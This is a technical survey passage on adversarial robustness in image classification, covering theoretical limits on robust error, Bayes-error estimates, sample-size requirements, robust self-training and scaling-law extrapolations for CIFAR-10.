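They compared the bounds for the full ten-class training sets with the best models whose robustness someone had proved mathematically.

| Dataset | $\ell_2$ budget | Lowest possible robust error on the training set | Error of the best certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
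| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the failure of training. The model errors come from a leaderboard, which normally scores models on images they were not trained on, whereas the zeros concern only the training images. The certified errors also include images that a model may classify robustly but for which the proof fails. A comparison on the same images avoids both problems. Dai and colleagues trained a network with TRADES on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships, and its robust error stayed around 60% at a budget where the optimum is close to zero. They suggest that the network may be unable to represent the best classifier or that the optimisation fails to find it.

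Yang and colleagues cite the optimal-transport results as further evidence for their conclusion. But when all images of different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the optimal-transport bound is automatically zero because there are no pairs to match. At the usual attack sizes, both results therefore reflect the same separation between classes in the same samples.

The lowest robust error on a sample is also, on average, no higher than $L$, the lowest robust error on the distribution. This is because the classifier that attains $L$ has an average error of $L$ on random samples, and the best classifier for each sample does at least as well. A clearly positive value on a large sample is therefore evidence of a limit that more data would not remove, but a value of zero is compatible with any $L$. On the Tsipras distribution with $\varepsilon=2\eta$, for example, $L$ is 5%, but the lowest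 robust error on every sample would be zero.

Pydi and Jog also calculated the lowest possible error for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and for augmented versions of these datasets, and obtained non-zero values. The values for augmented data depend on how well the added images imitate real variation. In any case, a non-zero value does not establish a trade-off, because an attack can lower the highest possible robust accuracy without creating one, as the $\ell_2$ attacks on the round Gaussian classes did.

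### Spread-out and concentrated data

Other proofs derive vulnerability from the geometry of high-dimensional space. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* contains one for data on a sphere and one for data in a cube, and Fawzi and co-authors proved a related result for images that a smooth generator produces from Gaussian noise. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, restate the result for the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions. Of two classes, take the one to which the classifier gives the smaller part of the sphere. The probability that an input of this class has an adversarial example within distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

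$$1-\alpha\beta\,\exp\Big(-\frac{n-1}{2}\varepsilon^2\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest density of the class anywhere on the sphere and $\beta$ depends only on the dimension.

The exponential factor arises because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. The other class covers at least half the sphere, so only a tiny part of the surface is more than $\varepsilon$ away from its region. With $n=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponential factor is about $2\times10^{-7}$. A class spread evenly over the sphere has almost none of its inputs in that tiny part, so nearly all of them are vulnerable. But a class with a very high peak density can have all its inputs there. In that case, $\alpha$ is so large that the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out.

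Pal and colleagues prove a result in the other direction. They assume the data lie in the unit ball, at least $\varepsilon$ from its surface, and consider $\ell_2$ attacks of size $\varepsilon$. If a classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta$, then at least one class has a fraction $1-\delta$ or more of its data in a set whose volume is at most a constant times $e^{-n\varepsilon}$.

To see why, choose a class that the classifier gets right under attack at least $1-\delta$ of the time. Let $A$ be the region with that label, and let $S$ be the part of $A$ that lies at least $\varepsilon$ inside it. Inputs that survive the attack must be in $S$, so $S$ contains at least $1-\delta$ of the class. Extending $S$ by $\varepsilon$ in every direction keeps it inside $A$. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which limits how little a set can grow when extended in this way, gives

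$$\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/n}\ge\mathrm{Vol}(S)^{1/n}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/n},$$

where $B$ is the unit ball. Since $A$ fits inside $B$, this implies

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)\le e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

Concentration of this kind is a weaker requirement than it sounds. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.99 has only about $4\times10^{-14}$ of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Pal and colleagues assume that all data lie at least $\varepsilon$ from the surface, which already confines the data to a set of volume $(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)$. The theorem adds that most of the class fills only a tiny part of the region that the classifier gives it. Even this tells us little if one label covers almost the whole ball. In their example, a dataset has 95% dogs and 5% cats, and always answering "dog" is quite robust however the images are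 spread.

Concentration is also not sufficient, since two classes could concentrate on the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. Each class $k$ must have at least $1-\delta$ of its data in a set $S_k$, and at most a share $\gamma$ of its data within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most $\delta+\gamma$. The proof is the same as for the nearest-support rule, except that the sets $S_k$ replace the supports and the classifier may err on the exceptions. With $\delta=\gamma=0$ the condition is essentially separation, but small positive values allow for the few mislabelled or ambiguous images that real datasets contain. The condition also limits how large a trade-off can be, because standard accuracy is at least as high as robust accuracy. If $\delta+\gamma$ were 0.1%, a single classifier would be within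 0.1 percentage points of both the best possible standard accuracy and the best possible robust accuracy.

They illustrate this with a distribution on the sphere to which the impossibility result does not apply. The first class has distances from a pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 has perfect standard accuracy, and an attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across it. Moving the boundary out to 0.11 protects those inputs. In high dimensions this barely reduces accuracy, because almost all of the second class lies close to the equator.

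The impossibility results and this example are compatible because they assume different distributions. Pal and colleagues take human vision as a sign that natural images are concentrated, but each class could be concentrated and still lie close to the others. Nobody has measured $\delta$ and $\gamma$ for photographs, and the nearest-neighbour distances don't give their values.

### Estimates of the Bayes error on images

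A positive Bayes error means that some inputs can occur with more than one label, so the supports overlap. One could look for this overlap without measuring distances by estimating how often an image's label is uncertain. This estimate has the same problem as the distances, because a dataset almost never contains the same image twice with different labels. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives an example with truncated normal distributions. Their Bayes error is 14.27%, but the direct estimate from a sample is undefined because no two sampled points coincide. The paper's solution is to average the label probabilities of nearby points. This works if nearby inputs have similar label probabilities, which is harder to justify for CIFAR-10, where the nearest image with a different label is on average 0.48 away in $\ell_\infty$ distance.

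Asking many people to label the same image avoids the need for neighbours. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, used CIFAR-10H, in which between 47 and 63 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They merged the ten classes into animals and everything else. If a share $\hat q_i$ of people call image $i$ an animal, the estimated Bayes error is

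$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min(\hat q_i,\,1-\hat q_i).$$

The estimated Bayes error was higher than the 0.05% test error of a vision transformer, although no classifier can have a lower error on a distribution than the Bayes-optimal one. Ushio and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a difference in labelling. The original labels come from searches for full-size pictures, but the people who labelled CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken versions and were less certain. The raw estimate therefore measures how ambiguous tiny images are to people rather than how unpredictable the official labels are.

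They correct for this by sorting the images by $\hat q_i$ and replacing each share with a probability fitted to the official labels, with the constraint that the probabilities never fall as $\hat q_i$ rises. The corrected estimates were much more plausible. With enough data, the method is reliable if people at least rank the images in the right order. Matching the official labels on average is not enough. In their example, two classes are equally common and never overlap. Assigning a probability of 50% to every image matches the label frequencies exactly but gives an estimated Bayes error of 50%, when the true value is zero.

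The precision is limited too. Ushio and colleagues prove that, with about 50 labels per image drawn from the correct distribution, the average estimate is too low by at most 0.28 percentage points. The previous bound was 55.7 points, but the new one is still more than five times the transformer's entire error. The task is also easy, because merging all animals into one class removes any confusion between cats and dogs. The method does not yet cover more than two classes.

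Even an exact value for the Bayes error would not show whether there is a trade-off between robustness and standard accuracy. Ushio and colleagues describe two classes whose inputs never overlap but whose labels are wrong at a fixed rate. The Bayes error equals that rate, yet if the two classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a robust classifier can reach the highest possible standard accuracy. A trade-off can also exist when the Bayes error is low. On the Tsipras distribution with $p=0.95$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the Bayes error is 0.05%, the same as the transformer's test error on animals, but the most robust classifier loses about five points of standard accuracy.

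## Problems where a robust classifier exists but training data run short

Sometimes a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust, but a learner cannot find it from the data available. A sample large enough for nearly perfect standard accuracy can be far too small for robustness. The amount of extra data needed depends heavily on the distribution, and in some constructed problems it is more than anyone could collect.

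### One example or the square root of the dimension

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used two round Gaussian classes again, but now the learner doesn't know where the classes are centred:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\theta,\,\sigma^2I),\qquad \|\theta\|_2=\sqrt d.$$

A typical component of $\theta$ has size 1, and the noise $\sigma$ grows like $d^{1/4}$. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights $w$ of a linear rule. After $n$ examples, each weight equals the true component plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

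Suppose that $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=6$ and every component of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The standard accuracy is then about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}\right),$$

and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker multiplies the number in the brackets by $1-\varepsilon a$, where $a$ is the average absolute weight. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.5$.

| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
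|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85 | 99.7% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | 2.53 | above 99.99% | 8% |
| 10 | 1.72 | above 99.99% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.35 | above 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 1 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

With one example, the noise in each weight is six times as large as the signal. This hardly matters for an unaltered input, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the input, and the products of the two mostly cancel over 10,000 features. But the attacker pushes every feature against the sign of its weight, so the effects of the noise in the weights add up.

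The rule withstands the attack only if $\varepsilon a$ is below 1. When noise dominates the weights, $a$ is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, so $n$ has to exceed roughly $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ grows like $\sqrt d$, the number of examples needed does too. In the table, the rule starts to withstand the attack at about 7 examples. With a hundred million features and $\sigma=60$, it needs about 700, although one example still gives 99.7% standard accuracy.

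Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learner does noticeably better under attack than guessing if $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. They draw $\theta$ at random from a standard normal distribution and work out what can be inferred about it from the sample. Given the sample, a new positive input is normally distributed around some vector $\bar z$, and a new negative input around $-\bar z$ with the same spread. With few examples, every component of $\bar z$ is small. If none exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The two classes then have the same distribution given the sample, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. For 20 examples with a hundred million features, $\sigma=60$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, their formula gives an expected robust error of at least 49.9% for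 every learner.

More data removes this obstacle. With components of equal size, the averaging rule converges to a classifier that is optimal both with and without an attack. With unequal components, the $\ell_\infty$ attack creates a population trade-off, as it does for the earlier Gaussian classes, but here both optimal rules have standard errors far too small to measure. The theorem concerns learners that must work for most values of $\theta$. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a learner with prior knowledge about $\theta$ could need fewer examples, and that real images may be less noisy than the model.

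### Binary features and rounding

The same sample size can be enough for robustness on a distribution that looks almost as hard. In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the pattern of its class with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. Nakkiran used essentially this distribution to show that linear rules can be too simple.

With 10,000 features that each match 58.3% of the time, using one training example directly as the weights again gives 99.7% standard accuracy. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.03 makes this rule wrong more than half the time, but rounding the features first, as in Nakkiran's example, keeps its accuracy at 99.7% for every budget below 1. Linear rules need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples (ignoring logarithmic factors) to withstand even budgets comparable to $\tau$, and no amount of data makes them robust above $3\tau$.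 The gap in sample size therefore comes from using linear rules.

Images in MNIST are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues also tried thresholding on them. When they replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. The original network could have learned such a layer by itself. On CIFAR-10, whose colours are not close to binary, thresholding made no significant difference.

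On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of three datasets, and reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. They conclude that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

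### A label hidden in a tiny coordinate

A factor of $\sqrt d$ is modest next to the one in Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Their "No Free Robustness" theorem uses a distribution much like Nakkiran's second construction, but here the obstacle is the amount of data instead of the amount of computation. The first $d-1$ coordinates are random signs. An arbitrary function $\varphi$ of these large coordinates determines the label, and the last coordinate gives the label away:

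$$y=\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}),\qquad x_d=\delta y,$$

where $\delta$ is tiny. Standard learning is trivial, because the sign of $x_d$ is always right. An attacker can erase $x_d$ with a budget of $\delta$ and reverse it with a budget of $2\delta$, so a robust classifier has to know $\varphi$.

Rounding the large coordinates and applying $\varphi$ gives a classifier with 100% accuracy under every perturbation smaller than 1. This classifier is also Bayes-optimal, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness at the population level. It ignores the non-robust feature $x_d$, which only duplicates information in the robust features.

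Learning $\varphi$ is the problem. Since $\varphi$ is arbitrary, its value at one combination of large coordinates says nothing about its value at another. Once the attacker has set $x_d$ to zero, a learner can do no better than guess on any combination that was missing from the training set. There are $2^{d-1}$ combinations, and $n$ examples cover at most $n$ of them, so the average robust accuracy over all choices of $\varphi$ is at most

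$$\frac12+\frac{n}{2^d}.$$

For 50,000 examples, the proof uses 23 coordinates. The 22 large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, so the sample covers at most 1.2% of them and robust accuracy cannot exceed 50.6%. A learner that memorises every combination it sees and guesses on the rest would need about 6.7 million examples for 90% robust accuracy and 16 million for 99%. With 100 large coordinates there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, so the gap still closes with infinite data, but not with any dataset that could be collected.

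Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are always enough if the data lie in a bounded region and a robust classifier exists. Suppose the inputs lie in the cube $[0,1]^d$ and some classifier is perfectly accurate under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $\delta$. Inputs of different classes are then at least $2\delta$ apart, so if a test input has a training example within $\delta$, the nearest-neighbour rule labels it correctly under any perturbation smaller than $\delta/2$.

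It remains to count how many examples it takes to put one near almost every test input. Divide the cube into $\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ boxes of side at most $\delta$. A box with probability $p$ contains no training example with probability at most $e^{-np}$, so it contributes at most $pe^{-np}\le1/(en)$ to the chance that a test input lands in an empty box. Adding up all the boxes shows that

$$n\ge37\,\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$$

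examples give an average robust accuracy of at least 99%. For 10 features and $\delta=0.25$ this is 39 million examples. For an image with 3,072 numbers and $\delta=8/255$ it is about $10^{4625}$, so the guarantee has no practical use for images unless their structure makes the problem much easier than the worst case.

### Equal worst-case costs

Two papers appear to reach the opposite conclusion. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) show that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. Montasser proves this when the class of classifiers contains a perfectly robust one, and Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover the case where it doesn't.

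Their results concern the number of examples that suffices for every distribution. This number is proportional to the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Linear rules have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the guarantee is on the order of $d$ examples with or without an attacker. This is consistent with the Gaussian model, where fewer examples suffice, one without an attacker and about $\sqrt d$ with one. The Gaussian classes are unusually easy to learn, though less so when the classifier must be robust.

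The tiny-coordinate problem is also consistent with the guarantee, which compares robust and ordinary learning within one class of classifiers. A class that contains only the sign of $x_d$ is trivial to learn from but includes no robust classifier. A class that includes every possible $\varphi$ has a VC dimension of at least $2^{d-1}$, so the guarantee requires exponentially many examples.

Adversarial training, the usual method, may fail even when there are enough data to learn a robust classifier, because it produces a single classifier. For some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, no method that outputs a single member of the class is guaranteed to become robust, however large the sample. Each trained classifier may fail on some perturbation of almost every new input. But classifiers trained on different subsamples tend to fail on different perturbations, so most of them classify any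 given perturbation correctly, and their majority vote is robust. Montasser proves that the number of classifiers in the vote may have to grow exponentially with the VC dimension, even with unlimited examples. Robust learning can therefore require a lot of computation even when it requires few examples.

### Training-set size and faint directions in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert looked for signs of their construction in real images. They trained networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, which makes it possible to prove robustness for each image against an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. Certified robust accuracy, the share of images with such a proof, is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

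In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, with the number of passes adjusted to keep total computation the same, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points. Extra computation on a fixed set of images helped much less. The pattern continued with a million artificial images from a diffusion model, although the gains eventually diminished for networks of fixed size. In the experiment with synthetic faces, by contrast, up to a million images brought no significant improvement for ordinary training.

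The networks were large enough to be robust on their training images. When trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, they had a certified robust accuracy of 93% on those images and 62% on the test images.

Prach and Lampert then asked whether CIFAR-10 has anything like the tiny coordinate. They computed its principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed some components from every image and trained an ordinary network and a robust one on what remained.

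| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of variance | Test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust test accuracy, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can use them to classify 85% of test images correctly. Even with only the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02% of the variance, it reaches 39%. A robust network can make almost no use of components this small, because small perturbations can overwhelm them. This result is more specific than the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues because it locates useful non-robust information in a fixed set of directions.

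The table also comes close to supplying the missing experiment on whether non-robust features are necessary. Adding the faint components to the first 512 raises standard test accuracy from 91% to 94%, but certified robust accuracy by only one point. If the three-point gain persisted with unlimited data, the faint components would be necessary for the highest standard accuracy. But in the tiny-coordinate problem, the corresponding gain is close to 50 points for any realistic sample and zero with unlimited data. The gain at 50,000 images could therefore be permanent, or the faint components could be compensating for stronger features that the classifier has not learned well enough.

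Prach and Lampert suggest that enforcing robustness makes CIFAR-10 a strictly harder task. They see the combination of components 1–16 with 513–3,072 as a real-data counterpart of their construction, because networks trained on it generalise well without a robustness requirement and badly with one. But they obtained this combination by deleting the components in between, which hold much of what a robust network uses, so the full dataset is a milder case.

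They also measured how the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. The rate matches data with about 28 dimensions, far fewer than 3,072. But doubling the training set still shortens the distance by only about 2.4%, and they estimate that a robust nearest-neighbour classifier would need around $10^{31}$ images. Networks need far fewer because they don't treat distant images as unrelated.

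### Correct labels that raise the standard error

In these examples, too little data mainly limits robust accuracy. It can also cause robust training to increase standard error (the error on unperturbed inputs), as a regression problem from Raghunathan and colleagues shows. In that problem, the true output is a noiseless linear function of the input.

Their example has three features. The true weights are $(1,0,1)$, and the learner has one training input, $(0,0,1)$, whose output is 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and standard training picks the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, $(0,0,1)$. An attacker can add $c(1,1,-1)$ to an input, for any $c$ between $-1$ and $1$. This never changes the true output, since $1+0-1=0$. Robust training therefore adds the altered input $(1,1,0)$, also with output 1, and the smallest weights that fit both inputs are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$.

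The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second has moved from its correct value of 0 to $\tfrac12$. Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies. If the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and the first two have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the expected squared error is

$$\lambda_1(w_1-1)^2+\lambda_2w_2^2.$$

With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. The extra input was correct, but the learner could satisfy the new constraint in more than one way, and the preference for small weights led to a solution with higher error.

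The remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled inputs. The learner trains a standard model and uses it to label these inputs. It then trains a robust model to fit the labelled data, to be stable under the allowed perturbations and to stay close to the standard model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs. The learner can estimate from those inputs which features vary most, and so avoid changing predictions where the change would add the most error. In the example, stability requires $w_1+w_2=1$. Minimising $w_1^2+10w_2^2$ under this constraint keeps the added error smallest and gives $w_1=\tfrac{10}{11}$ and $w_2=\tfrac1{11}$.

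| Training method | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.60 |
| With the altered input | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the standard model in this kind of problem, and that its robust error equals its standard error. With enough labelled data, robust self-training is unnecessary. Three labelled inputs that point in independent directions determine the three weights exactly, so standard and robust training both find the true function. The gap between them therefore reaches zero after a finite number of examples.

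### Unlabelled images in place of labelled ones

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the remedy on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images of a similar kind, against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
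| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improved standard and robust accuracy for both adversarial training and TRADES. The loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 when measured against standard self-training, which uses the same images, so at least part of the original loss was avoidable. The improvement also depends on training the learner to match the standard model's predictions on the images. A method that used them only to make predictions stable had a standard accuracy of 83.2%, below both TRADES and adversarial training.

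Against rotations and shifts, by contrast, robust training slightly raised standard accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

Unlabelled data also closes most of the gap in Schmidt's Gaussian model. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proves that self-training reaches high robust accuracy in this model even when the labelled examples alone are too few for any useful robustness. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that the number of unlabelled examples needed matches Schmidt's number of labelled ones up to a constant factor. This works because a few labelled examples are enough to train a standard classifier that is almost always right. That classifier can label the remaining examples, and the learner can then average all the examples to find the class centres. *Improving Adversarial Robustness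 via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the difference in sample size between standard and robust learning to a broader family of Gaussian models.

The learner therefore does not lack labels in these problems. The same is true of the tiny-coordinate problem, where the sign of $x_d$ labels every unaltered input perfectly. But the learner still needs exponentially many inputs in that problem, so unlabelled data helps only if the amount needed is realistic to collect.

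### When more data first widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can at first increase the difference between a robust model and a standard one. They use Gaussian classes with independent features and linear rules whose weights cannot exceed $W$ in absolute value. The loss is $-y\,w^\top x$, so a model does better the further its score lies on the correct side of zero.

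Under this loss, each learner's weight for a feature depends on $\hat\mu$, the average of the feature times the label. Standard training gives the feature a weight of magnitude $W$ with the same sign as $\hat\mu$. Robust training does the same if $|\hat\mu|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, and otherwise sets the weight to zero, because the attacker could take away more than the feature contributes.

Suppose there is one feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and $W=1$. The table gives the average difference between the two models' losses on unaltered inputs.

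| Training examples | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=0.9$ | $\varepsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

With one example, the standard model often gets the sign wrong, so using the feature is worth little. As the data grow, the standard model becomes more reliable. At $\varepsilon=0.9$ the robust model still discards the feature often, because $\hat\mu$ frequently falls below 0.9 by chance, and the gap widens. Eventually $\hat\mu$ settles near 1, both models use the feature, and the gap disappears. At $\varepsilon=1.5$ the robust model ends up always discarding the feature, and the gap grows towards 1. (The paper gives limits twice as large, but those would require the robust model to use the wrong sign instead of a zero weight. The factor doesn't affect when the gap grows or shrinks.)

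For features with the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap grows at every sample size if $\varepsilon>\mu$. If $\varepsilon<\mu$, it is certain to grow while

$$n<\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\;2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2,$$

and certain to shrink once $n$ exceeds a similar expression with a larger constant. Weak features and strong attacks both postpone the turning point. With $\mu=0.1$, $\sigma=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.09$, the gap grows for at least the first 1,800 examples and then vanishes in the limit. Features with binary values give the same overall pattern, though the gap oscillates around it.

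A related paper, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), examines only the robust model. As training data increase, the model's test loss falls steadily under weak attacks and mostly rises under strong ones. Under attacks of medium strength, the loss can fall, rise and fall again.

Chen and colleagues measure a gap in scores rather than accuracy, which restricts what the gap's limit can tell us, because a score can lie further from zero without changing any prediction. Their standard learner also gives every useful feature the same weight, which is usually not Bayes-optimal. In the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, the standard and robust learners would learn the same weights at $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the gap would vanish. The distribution still has a small population trade-off at that budget, because the Bayes-optimal and robust-optimal rules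 weight the features differently.

They also simulated linear regression with one normally distributed input, and the gap kept growing up to 20 examples, the largest sample they plotted, even at $\varepsilon=0.05$. This doesn't contradict Raghunathan and colleagues, who allow only perturbations that leave the true output unchanged. In these simulations, moving the input changes the true output, but the perturbed example keeps the original output, so a robust model has to be somewhat wrong about the true function.

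### What training curves can distinguish

Curves of accuracy against training-set size can't by themselves establish whether there is a population trade-off. A widening gap is no evidence of one, since the gap at $\varepsilon=0.9$ in the last table widens and later closes. A narrowing gap may level off above zero, and a flat gap may persist or close. In the tiny-coordinate problem with 22 large coordinates, the memorising learner has about 50% standard accuracy after 100 examples and 50.6% after 50,000, compared with 100% for the standard learner. This gap looks permanent, but it would be almost zero after 50 million examples.

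The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images is a useful clue because it shows that the learner hasn't yet found a rule that generalises. But the gap would also appear on the Tsipras distribution, where a flexible classifier could robustly memorise a finite sample even though no classifier exceeds 95% robust accuracy on new inputs at $\varepsilon=2\eta$. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also notes that continued adversarial training can improve the robust loss on training data while worsening robust test performance, so a curve built from the last step of each run can exaggerate the gap. Schmidt and colleagues reduced a similar problem by reporting, for each amount of data, the best result across several attack strengths and network sizes.

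Changing something other than the number of labelled examples is more informative. If unlabelled images, a thresholding layer or a majority vote recovers standard accuracy without reducing robust accuracy, the distribution did not make that part of the loss in accuracy unavoidable. Failure to recover the lost accuracy with any known method doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable, since an unknown method might recover it.

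No analysis of the sample can settle the question without further assumptions. Suppose we alter the tiny-coordinate problem with 100 large coordinates so that a fair coin determines the label instead of $\varphi$, while keeping $x_d=\delta y$. Under an attack with a budget of $2\delta$, the original problem has a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy. In the altered problem, every perfectly accurate classifier has zero robust accuracy, and no classifier exceeds 50% robust accuracy. If someone picks $\varphi$ at random, the two problems generate statistically identical data until some combination of large coordinates occurs twice. The chance of that in a billion examples is less than one in a trillion. Every learner would therefore produce the same curves on both problems, although only the altered one has a population trade-off.

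Repeated inputs would show whether $\varphi$ or a coin determines the labels. With 22 large coordinates, a sample of 50,000 contains about 300 pairs that match on all 22. The two labels in a pair always agree if $\varphi$ determines them, and disagree half the time if a coin does. Photographs almost never repeat, so one again has to assume, as when estimating the Bayes error, that similar pictures tend to have the same label.

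Curves can still put an upper limit on a trade-off. A single network with 91.8% standard and 58.5% robust accuracy shows that this level of robustness requires giving up at most 8.2 points of standard accuracy, provided that the test images are representative and a stronger attack would not lower the robust accuracy. Better networks tighten this limit, and calculating it does not require knowing the optimal classifier.

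## CIFAR-10 with hundreds of millions of training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a generative model trained on them can produce as many similar images as researchers have the compute to train on. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used such images to measure how robustness grows with the amount of data, then extrapolated to unlimited data. They trained their best network on 300 million different images, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set.

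### Loss as a function of model size and data

The extrapolation is based on many smaller runs. These trained WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million parameters. Each run used between 5 million and 100 million generated images, almost all of them only once, so a longer run always meant more data. The researchers also varied image quality by using seven generator settings. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. FID ranged from 35.5 for the worst setting to 1.65 for the best.

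All the networks trained with TRADES against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 8/255. Searching for a bad perturbation of every training image takes ten gradient steps, which makes each training step about nine times as expensive as in ordinary training. The researchers then calculated the TRADES loss on attacked CIFAR-10 test images and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

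where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. For perfect images, the fit gives $A=6.69$, $\alpha=0.24$, $B=9.89$, $\beta=0.23$ and $E=0.48$. For images from the best generator, $B$ is about 7.5 and $E$ about 0.56.

The data term $B/D^\beta$ is a finite-sample gap that unlimited data would remove. The model term $A/N^\alpha$ comes from the limited size of the network, so more data would not reduce it. This fits the diminishing returns that Prach and Lampert saw with networks of fixed size, although they suspected that the quality of the generated images also contributed. The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains even with unlimited data and network size.

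Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies using a straight line fitted to their results, $\text{accuracy} = 1.2575-0.7496\,L$, where $L$ is the loss. The table applies their formulas to a network with 316 million parameters and 100 million images from the best generator. The accuracies are for a 40-step gradient attack, which usually gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

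| What becomes unlimited or perfect | Predicted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.0% |
| Number of images | 79.1% |
| Number of images and size of the network | 83.7% |
| Number of images, size of the network and image quality | 89.8% |

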